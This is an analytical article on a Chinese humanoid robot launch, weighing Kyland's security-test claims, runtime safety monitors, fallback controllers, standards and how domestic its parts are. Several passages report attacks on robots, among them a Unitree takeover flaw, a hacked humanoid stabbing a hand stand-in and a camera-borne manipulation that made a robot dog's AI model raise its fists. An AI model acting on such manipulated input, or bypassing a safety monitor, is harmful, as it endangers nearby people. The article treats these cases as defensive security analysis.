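Two other accounts differ from this one. 紫牛新闻 places the test at the launch event and writes that the center "simulated" the three conditions. On 1 November, 中金在线 carried a promotional text about Kyland that describes an "on-site technical test" in several rounds, in which testers cut the power to a joint and simulated a network flood (more traffic than a computer can easily handle) and a Trojan (a harmful program disguised as a harmless one). Cutting a joint's power is much milder than "joint damage" suggests.

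Neither account mentions conventional robots. This is odd in a text promoting Kyland, which has the most reason to repeat that its rivals' robots failed. The writer may have left the comparison out to save space. But the CCTV sentence can also be read as a general remark about how conventional robots behave, in which case the center may not have tested any. Chinese nouns don't mark the plural, so the "robots" in Global Times's English version could have been a single machine.

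### Who did the testing?

The center's English name is the China Industrial Control Systems Cyber Emergency Response Team. According to UNIDO's *China Industrial Control Systems Cyber Emergency Response Team (CIC)*, a profile on a United Nations website, it dates from 1959 and is a public institution under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It specialises in industrial cybersecurity and offers services including consulting, research, testing and certification, so it should know how to attack a robot's computer.

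It is less clearly independent. In its November statement in e-works, Kyland describes Intewell as a "key product" of the same ministry. Kyland is also one of 14 organisations setting up the ministry's working group on standards for industrial operating systems. A state fund, which the ministry helped to create, plans to invest 120 million yuan (about $17 million) in Kyland's operating-system subsidiary, according to a company filing in 中财网's *控股子公司增资扩股引入战略投资者暨公司放弃优先认购权* (2026).

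Kyland announced the investment almost two months after the test, and there is no sign that it influenced the result. But the ministry that oversees the center wants this technology to succeed, so the center's reputation is a poor substitute for a published method.

If the center has published a report, neither Kyland nor the press has cited it. A company that received a favourable report from a state laboratory would normally quote the report number.

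### Was it a demonstration or a formal evaluation?

The security test was probably closer to a demonstration. CCTV calls it a "technical verification" (技术验证), which is not the name of any certificate. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, a full test report identifies the client, the item tested, the method and the dates. The news coverage gives none of these, not even the robot's model name.

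China has more formal testing options. EtherCAT's *China Software Testing Center (CSTC)* describes another state laboratory, guided by the same ministry, which set up a national robot testing platform in 2015 and is approved to certify mechanical equipment. Kyland would have a connection there too, because the laboratory's parent institute is another founder of the standards group.

紫牛新闻 is probably right that at least some of the testing took place at the launch. CCTV and the Securities Times probably worked from a text prepared in advance, which would mean the organisers knew the result before the event began. The center may have run several rounds beforehand and repeated a few of them for the audience.

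A demonstration is some evidence that the robot is secure, since a robot that failed at the first attack would be hard to show in public. But the organisers can choose attacks they know it will survive.

### What is missing?

Anyone trying to interpret the result would need at least the following:

- **The comparison robots.** Their models, software versions and security settings matter a great deal. A Unitree G1 as Mayoral-Vilches found it, with outdated software and a shared encryption key, would be an easy opponent.
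- **The attacks.** A flood from across the room is very different from one by somebody with a cable plugged into the robot's chest.
- **The number of trials.** "Several rounds" could mean three.
- **The pass criteria.** "Kept operating safely" could mean that the robot finished its task, or only that it stayed upright.
- **The client.** Whoever commissioned the work may also have chosen the attacks and supplied the conventional robots.

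The number of trials limits what a record without failures can prove. A robot that fails 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing three rounds in a row. By the same standard, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% after ten rounds without a failure, and it takes 59 such rounds to bring that upper limit below 5%.

A comparison needs fewer trials if the difference is large. Suppose five conventional robots all failed and five new ones all survived. If the architecture made no difference, chance would produce this split only once in 252 times. The bigger worry is that robots from different makers also differ in their batteries, motors, balance programs and passwords, and any of these could explain the result.

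A Chinese test of robots' judgement, rather than their resistance to attack, shows that organisers can publish such details. In November the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several universities released a safety evaluation with more than 20,000 test cases, which both AI models and people score, according to a CCTV report in 每经网's *聚焦应用安全 具身智能评测体系发布* (2026). One robot scored zero for carrying out a dangerous instruction perfectly, so the organisers evidently don't treat smooth operation as proof of safety.

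### A joint without power

The difficulty of the joint test depends mostly on which joint lost power. If the robot is standing with its feet 20 centimetres apart and its knees bent, and one knee goes limp, the other foot has to carry all the weight. The robot's centre of mass is 10 centimetres to the side of that foot's middle, but a foot 10 centimetres wide can balance the body only if the centre of mass is within 5 centimetres of its middle. The robot starts to tip and has to take a step with a leg that can't hold it up, so it will probably fall regardless of its operating system.

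If an elbow loses power, any decent humanoid should stay standing, provided the fault doesn't spread beyond the arm.

The architecture can help prevent that spread, since AUTBUS tolerates a dead joint better than a simple EtherCAT chain does. This fits the reported "circuit failure" well, because the Chinese term, 线路失效, can also mean a failed communication line. But foreign buses can be wired to avoid the problem too, so the result may depend on how the maker wired the comparison robot.

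Faults can also spread through the power supply. A short circuit in one motor can briefly lower the voltage throughout the robot and make the main computer restart, which would look like a "sudden shutdown". The remedy is a fuse for each joint and a protected power supply for the computer, neither of which is among the four parts of Kyland's architecture.

### A flooded network

Kyland's design should do best under a network flood. An ordinary gigabit connection can deliver about 1.5 million small packets a second. If the processor spends one microsecond on each, handling the flood takes up one and a half cores. A balance program that shares a core with this work may miss its deadlines, which can make the robot fall. With cores reserved for control, the flood would slow the AI but not the balance program.

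Real-time Linux can also reserve some cores for control and handle network traffic on the others, and a filter in the network hardware can discard excess traffic before it reaches any core. So Intewell's advantage may be large over a badly configured Linux robot but small over a well-configured one.

AUTBUS probably contributes less. Its timetable stops one device from crowding out another, as long as all of them follow it. But CAN and EtherCAT lines to the joints don't normally carry traffic from the robot's Wi-Fi either, so a flood of outside traffic would have to get through the robot's computer first.

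A flood also tests only whether the robot stays available. To take over a robot, an attacker needs just a few messages that it accepts as genuine, and a deterministic bus would deliver those on time too. The defence is to check who sent each command and whether the sender has permission. None of the launch reports mentions such checks.

### A virus on board

The result of the virus test depends on where the testers put the virus. If they put it among the AI programs, and those run on Linux, isolation should protect the control programs. If it arrived in a software update for the control programs, isolation would help little, and the robot would need to check the update's digital signature and refuse to install it.

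The robot could also have passed simply because a virus written for Linux won't normally run on Intewell's real-time side, just as a Windows program won't normally run on a phone. This incompatibility protects the robot while few people write attacks for Intewell, but the protection would weaken if Intewell became common.

A virus can do harm without disturbing the motors. It could record video in a factory or a home and send it out while the robot walks normally. It could also give the control programs a harmful plan through the channel the AI is allowed to use. In both cases, it could still be true that the robot kept operating.

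### What have attackers done to other robots?

In most published attacks on commercial robots, an unauthorized person has gained control of a robot that still works well. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree models, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. An attacker could use it to take full control of a robot, and the attack could spread to others nearby.

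Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) relays a similar warning from Chinese security researchers that disruptive behaviour could spread between humanoids even when they are offline. The blog is a weak source, but the Unitree flaw makes the warning easier to believe.

Attackers could also cause physical harm. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a test, shared at the robotics conference IROS, in which a hacked humanoid stabbed a stand-in for a human hand. A robot can only do this if its joints work and its commands arrive on time, so it could meet a criterion of "kept operating" while injuring someone.

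Some attacks target neither the operating system nor the bus. At a Taiwanese security conference, researchers from VicOne manipulated a robot dog's AI model through its camera. The dog raised its fists when it should have made a heart sign, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. VicOne sells security for cars and robots, so it benefits from alarming demonstrations, and its researchers had trained the model. But the attack illustrates a gap in the Yichang test as published. A manipulated AI model sends its commands through the normal channel, and separating it from the control programs doesn't help them detect the manipulation.

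### Good design or Chinese design?

Most of the protections that could explain the Yichang result do not depend on Chinese technology. The German-made PikeOS also separates AI from control, and anyone can build a ring network, protect the computer's power supply or check software signatures.

Chinese origin could help in other ways. A foreign government would find it harder to cut off security updates or order a supplier to add a back door, and Chinese inspectors could probably get better access to Intewell's source code than to a closed foreign system's. Intewell doesn't have that last advantage over Linux or ROS, whose code anyone can read. But while Intewell is little used, fewer outsiders look for its mistakes.

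Unitree is a counterexample, because researchers found some of the best-documented flaws in software that a Chinese company wrote. A buyer outside China might also worry about Chinese back doors for the same reason Chinese officials worry about American ones.

证券时报's company report says that the architecture guarantees both "intrinsic security" and "industrial sovereignty". An attack test can provide evidence about security but not about sovereignty, which depends on who controls the code, the chips and the factories.

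### A test that would settle it

IEC 62443, a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems, would be a good starting point. It sorts security requirements into seven groups. The published descriptions of the Yichang test touch on three of them at most:

| IEC 62443 requirement | Question for a humanoid | In the published test? |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | Does it check who is sending commands? | Not mentioned |
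| Use control | Can a camera program command the legs? | Not mentioned |
| System integrity | Does it reject altered software? | Perhaps, with the simulated Trojan |
| Data confidentiality | Can an outsider get its video and audio? | Not mentioned |
| Restricted data flow | Can a program on the AI side reach the joints directly? | Perhaps, depending on where the Trojan was |
| Timely response to events | Does it record an attack and alert someone? | Not mentioned |
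| Resource availability | Does it keep its balance during a flood? | Yes, with the simulated flood |

Joint damage is missing from the table because it is mainly a matter of functional safety.

The standard also has four security levels. Level 1 covers accidental misuse, level 2 simple deliberate attacks, level 3 skilled attackers who know industrial systems, and level 4 attackers who also have extensive resources. Saying that the robot met level 2 in a named configuration would be far more informative than "stringent". China has adopted the part on system requirements as a national standard, GB/T 35673, so the center could use it without foreign help.

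A fair test would also need physical trials, because IEC 62443 was not written for machines that fall over when they lose power. The testers could use four identical LimX robots with the same balance program and vary only the architecture. The first would run Linux and ROS the way makers usually ship them. The second would run ROS on real-time Linux, with reserved cores, security functions switched on and a ring network. The third would run Kyland's architecture, and the fourth would run a foreign system such as PikeOS.

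If only the ordinary Linux robot failed, careful design would explain the result. If Kyland's robot were the only one to survive, Kyland would have something valuable that its competitors lack, though that wouldn't show that being Chinese was the reason. The testers could then swap one part at a time, for example by running Intewell over EtherCAT, to find out which part made the difference.

The AI should run at full load throughout. The testers should publish the pass criteria beforehand, including the longest acceptable control delay, the forces the robot may exert and the data it may send out. Sixty trials per robot under each of the three conditions make 720 trials, or 60 hours of testing at five minutes each, which is not much for a claim about a whole industry.

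The trials would have to vary the robot's posture, its task and the timing of the attack. Repeating the same software attack 60 times under the same conditions may show little more than doing it once, since the same program tends to fail or keep working the same way each time.

Fixed trials can't cover attacks that the organisers haven't thought of, so an independent team should also spend several weeks trying to break into all four robots, with the same time and access for each. Most security researchers know Linux much better than Intewell, so Kyland would need to give the team documentation and training. Otherwise its robot might win only because the team didn't know the system. The team could publish the effects of its attacks straight away and hold back the methods until the suppliers had fixed the flaws.

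Some evidence will take longer to gather, such as how many flaws outsiders find in Intewell and AUTBUS once robots are in use, and how many days Kyland takes to fix them.

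## Can the architecture stop an AI-controlled robot from hurting people?

The boldest safety claim at the launch was about the robot's normal operation, when nobody is attacking it. In the CCTV text, 许 and 魏 write that the architecture draws "rigid safety boundaries" (刚性安全边界) around the robot's autonomous behaviour, so that it will not endanger people or disrupt production. They call this a safety "Harness" for physical AI, using the English word that AI engineers use for the software around a model that controls which tools it can use. 紫牛新闻 goes further, saying the design rules out injuries "from the bottom layer".

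None of these reports specifies the boundaries, such as a maximum force or speed or a minimum distance from a person, or describes what the robot does when it reaches one. The Kyland text in 中金在线 names two mechanisms, functional safety and isolation between partitions. Isolation doesn't stop a dangerous command that arrives through the proper channel. None of the three conditions in the security test involved a person.

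Li Qingdu makes a better case for the claim in his interview with Global Times. "What AI 'thinks' is one thing, and what a robot 'does' is another," he says, so a reliable and secure system is needed between them. He cites worries at recent robot competitions that robots could collide with people, and says the architecture can keep the AI's behaviour within physical and system-level boundaries.

Li is right that something has to stand between the AI model and the robot's body. Nobody can prove that a model with billions of parameters will never swing an arm at someone, so a simpler program has to check its commands. A reliable control layer will still transmit harmful commands unless someone writes limits into it, and Kyland has not published any.

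### How a hard boundary works

The usual design has two parts, a monitor and a fallback controller. In every control cycle, the monitor receives the AI's command, the joint readings and the distance to the nearest person. It predicts how the robot would move over the next fraction of a second if it followed the command, and checks that prediction against safety limits. It then passes the command on, reduces it, or hands control to the fallback controller, which only brings the robot to a safe state. The AI must have no other route to the joints, or it could bypass the monitor.

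Some limits are easy to check. An elbow motor that produces 30 newton-metres of torque pushes with about 100 newtons at the end of a 30-centimetre forearm. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work beside people, allows 140 newtons of steady force on a hand but only 65 on a face. A monitor would have to keep the elbow's torque below about 20 newton-metres whenever the arm might press on somebody's face. The force of a blow depends on the arm's speed and mass, so the monitor also needs a speed limit.

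Distance limits work best if they tighten gradually. One simple rule is

maximum approach speed = 2 × (distance − 0.5),

with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second. At 1.5 metres from a person, the robot's hand may approach at 2 metres per second. At 0.6 metres it may approach at only 0.2, and at half a metre it has to stop approaching. Suppose that at 0.6 metres the AI tells the hand to move towards the person at 0.6 metres per second and sideways at 0.3. The monitor cuts the first speed to 0.2 and leaves the second alone.

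Engineers call the mathematical version of this rule a control barrier function. *CBF-RL* (2025) describes the filters that apply it, which are designed to change a command only as much as the rule requires. A robot can therefore keep working near people instead of stopping at every small violation.

At a distance of 1.2 metres, the rule allows a closing speed of 1.4 metres per second, so if someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, it has to back away at 0.2 metres per second. At 0.7 metres, it has to back away at 1.2 metres per second. If a wall blocks its retreat, no command satisfies the rule, and the fallback controller has to take over.

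A filter also has to run for as long as the robot does. *CBF-RL* proposes using the filter during training instead, so that the AI learns to stay within the limit, and describes a humanoid that climbs stairs without a filter afterwards. This may produce smoother movement, but it removes the independent check. Training doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay within the limit, because nobody can inspect the network and confirm that it will do so in every situation.

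Kyland's architecture could be a good place for a monitor, because Intewell and AUTBUS are designed to provide the protected processor core, memory and bus time it needs. That makes it possible to build a hard boundary, but the launch reports don't show that Kyland or LimX has built one.

### A gentle touch can be the wrong act

*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a Unitree G1 fitted with a filter of this kind. An operator in a virtual-reality headset moved the robot's arms to work one of two neighbouring wall switches with a tool fixed to its right wrist. Before the arms moved, the researchers used images from the robot's head camera to model the walls and the switch to avoid as boxes. The filter checked commands at a nominal 50 times a second and kept the tool at least 5 centimetres from every box. If the tool reached that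 boundary and the operator kept pushing, the arm returned to its starting pose and waited for permission to continue.

The robot operated the correct switch in all ten rounds in which the target stayed the same, and it never operated the wrong one in any of the twelve rounds. In a separate simulation with push buttons, the robot finished safely in all nine runs with the filter and in five of nine without it. The runs were paired, and in four pairs only the robot with the filter finished safely. If the filter made no difference, all four would favor it by chance one time in 16, so the evidence is encouraging but not strong.

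Force and speed limits also don't cover every danger in this task. Pressing a switch takes little force, but a robot that presses the wrong one could put voltage on a line that somebody is repairing. The filter can prevent this only because the operator has selected the correct switch. If an AI chose the switch, the monitor would get its most important information from the system it was supposed to check.

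Electricity companies have the same problem with human workers and solve it with procedures. One American utility that Liu and colleagues cite requires the worker to carry the switching program, check the device's nameplate and location, and confirm the sequence before touching anything. A robot's monitor could plausibly do something similar by comparing the nameplate with an approved work order. This would be much harder in a home. A robot could hand someone the wrong pills while moving slowly, gently and at a safe distance, and nobody could list every such mistake in advance.

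Even a simple distance limit depends on how the robot measures distance. The researchers built their model of boxes once, while the robot stood still, so it would not include a colleague who leaned in after the robot started moving. A monitor that protects people needs live measurements, preferably from a sensor such as a laser scanner, which can detect an obstacle without an AI model recognising it as a person. If the monitor and the planner rely on the same AI model to interpret camera images, a single mistake by that model can make both fail.

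### Why cutting the power doesn't work

As a last resort, the safety system of a robot arm bolted to a factory floor cuts the power, and brakes hold the arm still. But a walking humanoid needs power to stay upright, so cutting it causes a fall. Ding, Cui and colleagues, who work for Siemens, call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026).

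The fall can injure someone. If a stiff rod as tall as the 165-centimetre Oli tips over, its top hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. Oli would probably land more slowly if its knees folded, but it weighs about 55 kilograms.

The gap also makes certification difficult. In a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine, two monitored switches cut the power, and the probability of a dangerous failure is about 1.5 in a billion per hour. In a humanoid, a balance program has to bring the robot to a controlled stop instead, and Ding and colleagues have no comparable figure for that program.

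They built a work cell in which a G1 carried small cubes between two stations. A light curtain, a row of beams across the open side, detected anyone who entered, and a certified safety controller sent the stop command by radio. To test what happened if the radio failed, they interrupted communication in four ways, three times each. The robot stopped in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time and kept its balance. But by the standard applied above to the Yichang test, twelve trials without a fall are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%.

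On the robot, an industrial control program received the stop command and passed it to the balance program. Ding and colleagues could not claim certification for this step because the G1's computer is not safety-rated. They conclude that certification currently extends only as far as the handover between the two programs.

Kyland's architecture is in roughly the same position. If Kyland demonstrated a certified version of Intewell on a safety-rated chip, with a tested handover to LimX's balance program, it would fill a gap left by Siemens researchers. So far, Kyland has not named Intewell's certificates or the chip.

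### How reliable is a fallback controller?

In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a fallback controller to bring the G1 to a stop without falling. In simulation, the controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement, most of which differed from the walking it had trained on. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second, but stopping became much harder between 2 and 3.

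They also trained two neural networks to estimate whether the robot can still stop upright. The robot attempts a stop only if both networks' estimates were favourable in each of the last five readings, which cover about a tenth of a second. Otherwise it switches its motors to damping, so they resist movement but no longer hold the body up, and the robot sinks to the floor.

In a test of 16,161 stops, a robot that always tried to stay upright would have fallen 797 times. The networks wrongly approved only 31 of those 797 stops, but they also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. A robot with the check would therefore have gone down 2,288 times, counting deliberate falls. This is safer for a bystander only if the deliberate falls are much gentler than the failed stops, and Long and colleagues describe their fall controller as intentionally simple.

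The check was also less reliable on unfamiliar movements. In one comparison using the human recordings, the two estimates together approved 18.5% of the stops that ended in a fall.

The researchers tested five movements 30 times each on a physical G1. The robot failed to stop safely in 5 of 90 attempts at the three easiest movements and in 28 of 30 at the hardest. For the fourth movement, the paper lists one failure but later gives a failure rate of 50%, so at least one figure is wrong.

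A monitor can also act before anyone presses the emergency button. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate, as the robot works, the chance that it could stop safely. If the estimate drops below a set threshold, the fallback controller takes over while a safe stop is probably still possible. To produce training data, they copied states from a real robot's logs into a simulator, triggered a stop from each one and recorded whether the robot fell or hit something. They concentrated on borderline cases because most ordinary states are easy to stop from and the network learns little from them.

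Ding and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this monitor, say the monitor can reduce the risk but doesn't provide a certifiable guarantee. A limit on joint torque can be "hard" because it can be a fixed number, but the limit of what a humanoid can recover from is an estimate, so the robot will sometimes end up in a state it can't recover from. A cautious threshold would make that rarer but cause more unnecessary stops.

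Agility Robotics, an American company, has a more practical solution. Its Digit 5 humanoid monitors the area for people and moves out of the way, stops or sits down, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You* (Tangermann, 2026). A seated robot has less far to fall, so its safety system could presumably cut the power without much danger. But the evidence comes mainly from the company and its promotional video, and the robot may not have time to sit down if someone approaches quickly.

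Digit 5 uses Nvidia's IGX Thor computer for this monitoring. In June 2026, Nvidia launched Halos for Robotics, which combines AI computing and safety functions in one platform. *Nvidia First to Roll Out Full-Stack Safety System for Physical AI* (James, 2026) reports that Halos pairs IGX Thor with safety-certified software and an accredited inspection laboratory, and that Agility is the first company to adopt it. So a foreign supplier announced its own version of a harness, and named the computer it runs on, about three months before Yichang. Halos competes directly with what Kyland claims to offer, though it doesn't make every robot that uses it safe.

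### How much distance does a stop need?

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot walks towards the person at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to detect the person and react, then 0.4 seconds to stop, during which it travels another 0.2 metres. To avoid contact, the robot has to detect the person at a distance of at least

1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 metres.

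The first term is how far the person walks before the robot stops, the second is how far the robot walks before it starts to brake, and the third is its braking distance. The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second comes from ISO 13855, the standard for placing protective devices such as light curtains. A real installation would add a margin for measurement errors and for an outstretched arm.

The person and the robot approach each other at 2.6 metres per second, so the 0.75 milliseconds that a 4-kilohertz bus saves per cycle shorten this distance by about 2 millimetres. Other changes make a much bigger difference:

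| Change to the example | Distance needed (metres) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.10 |
| Bus cycle 0.75 milliseconds shorter | 1.098 |
| Detection one camera frame (33 milliseconds) sooner | 1.01 |
| Robot walks at half the speed and brakes equally hard | 0.58 |
| Robot takes 1 second to stop | 2.36 |

The half-speed figure is optimistic for a humanoid, because even a slowly walking robot has to put its raised foot down before it can stand still. The one-second figure is realistic, since Ding and colleagues give a stopping time of 0.3 to 1 second for the G1. By comparison, their light curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, and their safety controller takes at most 40 milliseconds to process the signal.

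The estimated worst-case total delay is about 1.1 seconds, in which a person would walk 1.76 metres. That is more than the shorter side of the 3 by 1.5 metre cell, even without counting the robot's own movement. A faster bus would hardly shorten the delay.

Preventing long delays would help more. If a heavy AI workload stalled the safety program for 100 milliseconds, the required distance would grow by 26 centimetres. Isolation that reliably prevents such a stall would, in this example, save over 100 times as much distance as the faster bus cycle. The figure that should be published for bystanders' safety is the longest delay between detecting a person and starting to brake.

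The calculation also assumes that the robot stays on its feet. If it detects a person at 1.1 metres, it stops just as they reach it. If it then falls forwards, a robot of Oli's height could hit someone up to 1.65 metres away. To stop while the person is still beyond that range, it would have to detect them at 2.75 metres, which is more free space than many workshops or living rooms have.

### Do any safety standards cover this robot?

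*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that safety standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the research was about physical safety, with less on standards and cybersecurity.

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, received a major revision in 2025. Together with ISO/TS 15066, it describes several ways for people and robots to work near each other. The robot can stop when someone enters its area, slow down as they approach, limit its force, or let a person guide it by hand. Ding and colleagues argue that these methods rely on a stopped robot being safe, so they help decide when a humanoid should stop but not how it can stop without falling.

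Other standards leave the same gap. When ISO proposed a new standard, it explained that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, and ISO 13482, which covers personal and service robots, doesn't apply to industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap in standards for robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO lists it as a committee draft, so experts can still change its requirements, and it must pass further votes before publication. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it in Europe. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover LimX's Luna in a shopping mall or any humanoid in a home. A second part, on installing such robots in a particular workplace, is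 still to come.

China is also developing its own standards. On 28 February 2026, a committee under the industry ministry released a national framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) reports that more than 120 research institutions, companies and users helped write it. The framework has six parts, one of which covers safety and ethics throughout a robot's life. According to 环球网's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026), the committee also published a list of priority projects and an industry initiative on safe development.

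The framework sets out which standards China needs, but it isn't a test that a robot can pass. In August, 殷成欣, who heads development planning at the committee's secretariat, told 杨 (2026) that the committee had presented its research progress on the safety framework in July. The plan combines "active" and "passive" safety and covers a robot's life from development and training to retirement. Its aims include making it possible to identify risks, constrain behaviour and trace responsibility. These are sensible aims, and constraining behaviour is close to what Kyland promises, but the committee would still have to turn them into measurable limits.

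The ministry then proposed writing at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including some on safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The public could comment until 23 September, five days before the Yichang launch, so the "rigid safety boundaries" probably don't refer to a completed set of Chinese safety standards for humanoids. The launch reports don't name any standard that defines these boundaries.

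A factory that wants a humanoid now can put certified safety equipment around the robot, as Ding and colleagues did. A light curtain and a safety controller don't depend on the AI's judgement or on who made the operating system. But the robot must still be able to stop without falling over. Keeping people out of its area also removes much of the reason to buy a robot that can work beside them.

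## Is it the world's first, and is it fully Chinese?

Whether the Yichang robot was the world's first depends on what "first" means. It could mean the first robot with Kyland's architecture, the first complete humanoid whose electronic architecture had all four parts from China, or just the first such machine shown to the public.

Kyland's July announcement, as reported by 第一财经, suggests that at least one robot had probably used its architecture before. Kyland was already shipping the architecture, and at least some of the buyers presumably put it in robots. Several robot makers had also completed "adaptation and verification" (适配验证), though that could mean bench tests with a computer and a few joints.

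The narrower claim in the joint announcement in 财经网 holds up better than the one in CCTV's report. The robot could still be the first among complete humanoids if the July customers built only robot arms, robot dogs or wheeled machines.

Kyland could answer that the July customers didn't have all four parts. The version that 钛媒体 reported in June had no AI chip. If Kyland added the chip to the list only in September, the Yichang robot may well have been the first with the full set. However, the July announcement promised a Chinese foundation that was controllable "from 'brain' to 'joint'". Unless "brain" meant only software, the July architecture either already had a Chinese AI chip, which weakens the September claim, or wasn't "fully domestic" when Kyland first called it that.

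The claim to the first public showing is the least impressive, but it is the easiest to accept because there is no sign that a humanoid using Kyland's complete architecture was shown at an earlier event.

### Who got part of the way earlier?

Several Chinese companies had already put domestic operating systems or chips in robots. The best-known of these operating systems is OpenHarmony, the open-source relative of Huawei's HarmonyOS. GMT8 Press' *Open source Hongmeng reveals the latest progress* (2025) describes a plan for a working group on embodied AI that would support full-size humanoids. Nine months later, at Huawei's developer conference, Songyan Power showed a version of its N2 humanoid that runs OpenHarmony, according to GMT8 Press' *Songyan Power releases the first open-source Hongmeng robot* (2026).

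Kai Hong, a Shenzhen company, has built a robot operating system on OpenHarmony. DIGITIMES Asia's *China launches OpenHarmony robot OS for humanoids and AI robotics* describes the second version, M-Robots OS 2.0, which coordinates different types of robots and AI agents. Sacra's *Leju leverages Pangu via HarmonyOS*, an investor research page and a weaker source, reports that Leju's KUAVO humanoid runs on HarmonyOS.

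Whether the N2 counts as having a Chinese operating system depends on how Linux is treated, because OpenHarmony commonly uses the Linux kernel on larger devices. The Yichang robot probably runs Linux too, alongside Intewell, for its AI, so a rule that excludes the N2 for using Linux may also exclude the Yichang robot. If Linux is acceptable once a Chinese community maintains it, the N2 had a Chinese operating system more than three months before the Yichang robot did. Kyland could fairly reply that Intewell keeps Linux out of the control loop, but that doesn't make the rest of the software Chinese.

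AGIROS, a Chinese open-source project for robot software, is both a rival and a partner. At its developer conference on 24 July, the project's chairman, Jiang Dayong, reported more than 10 million lines of code, over 1,800 software packages and more than 1,200 developers, according to A5创业网's *以开源筑基，以生态聚智* (2026). Developers had adapted AGIROS to more than 20 robot bodies, and it had five commercial versions. Kyland helped run the conference and received one of the project's awards.

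Kyland probably needs something like AGIROS to replace ROS. The company report in 证券时报 presents the architecture as an alternative to "Linux/ROS", but Intewell mainly replaces Linux, and replacing ROS takes a different kind of software. At the conference, Kyland's product manager Chen Xi described Intewell as working closely with AGIROS's higher-level software, so AGIROS is the most likely replacement for ROS in Kyland's architecture, although the launch reports don't mention it. AGIROS's own code is probably based heavily on ROS.

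Some robots also used Chinese chips before September. 彭 and 郑 (2026), in *钢铁独角兽，试装中国芯*, report that AgiBot, a large humanoid maker in Shanghai, uses some Chinese chips for motion control, joints and communication. AgiBot was also in the early stages of working with more than one Chinese supplier of computing power. TARS (它石智航) planned to put a 560-TOPS Chinese chip in its A3, a two-armed robot on wheels. The chip designer Hygon showed an inspection robot for computer rooms that runs on a Hygon processor. Tiangong 3.0, the Beijing humanoid, already used a Chinese chip, the D-Robotics S600, for its AI.

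Some of these suppliers combine AI and control as Kyland does. *世界模型之下，国产芯片的两场硬仗* (赵, 2026) describes D-Robotics' S100, released in June 2025, which puts a general processor, an AI accelerator and a real-time microcontroller on one chip. In September, Rockchip demonstrated its RK3588 and a new AI coprocessor, the RK1828, driving a robot arm that recognised, located and picked up workpieces. That pair is another possible choice for the Yichang robot, though there is no direct evidence that LimX used it.

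None of these companies has documented a humanoid that combines a Chinese operating system, bus, programming tool and AI chip, so the claim about the full set may be true. But Kyland chose those four parts, and the list suits its products. A humanoid with OpenHarmony, an S600 and Chinese-made CAN chips would fail the test because the CAN protocol came from Germany forty years ago, and perhaps because it lacked an equivalent of MaVIEW. Most buyers would consider such a robot about as Chinese as the one in Yichang.

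### How far down does "fully domestic" go?

紫牛新闻 calls the architecture "100%" domestic, but the percentage means little without a rule for calculating it. China's government procurement rules, in force since January 2026, classify a product as domestic mainly by whether it was made in a factory in China. The government plans to add a minimum share of Chinese component costs for each type of product. Until it sets one for robots, a LimX robot assembled in China could probably qualify even with an onboard Nvidia computer.

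Kyland evidently means something stricter. The table separates the layers at which a part can be Chinese or foreign.

| Layer | Operating system, bus and tools | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | Chinese | Chinese according to Kyland, but unnamed |
| Design | Chinese, according to Kyland | Undisclosed |
| Source code | Intewell's kernel: Chinese, according to Kyland. Any Linux or ROS code: foreign in origin | Undisclosed |
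| Standards and patents | AUTBUS: international, led by China. The Ethernet standard it requires: foreign in origin | Undisclosed |
| Instruction set | Undisclosed for the processor that runs Intewell | Undisclosed |
| Chip-design software | Undisclosed for the processor and bus chips | Undisclosed |
| Factory and equipment | Undisclosed for the processor and bus chips | Undisclosed |

Kyland has a good case that its software and bus are Chinese in brand and design, but the evidence does not extend to the hardware. The September list omits the microcontrollers in the joints and, unless it is part of the unnamed AI chip, the processor that runs Intewell.

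An instruction set defines the basic commands a processor can carry out. Rockchip's RK3588 uses processor cores and an instruction set from Arm, a British company. Hygon's processors use x86, the instruction set of Intel and AMD, and grew out of a 2016 licence from AMD. If Kyland chose either supplier, its chip would have a Chinese brand but use a foreign instruction set. Kyland could avoid this with LoongArch, which the Chinese company Loongson developed, or with RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may use.

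Engineers use specialised software to lay out a chip's transistors, which often number in the billions. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence dominate this market, along with Siemens, a German company that develops much of its software in the United States. China has its own supplier, Empyrean, but designers of advanced chips have generally needed foreign tools for at least some steps. In 2025, the US government restricted sales of this software to China for about six weeks.

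The factory is the hardest layer to make domestic. Rockchip specifies an 8-nanometre process for the RK3588, so Samsung almost certainly makes it in South Korea. A chip made by SMIC, China's largest contract manufacturer, would pass the factory test but probably still fail the equipment test, because SMIC's production lines rely heavily on Dutch, Japanese and American machines.

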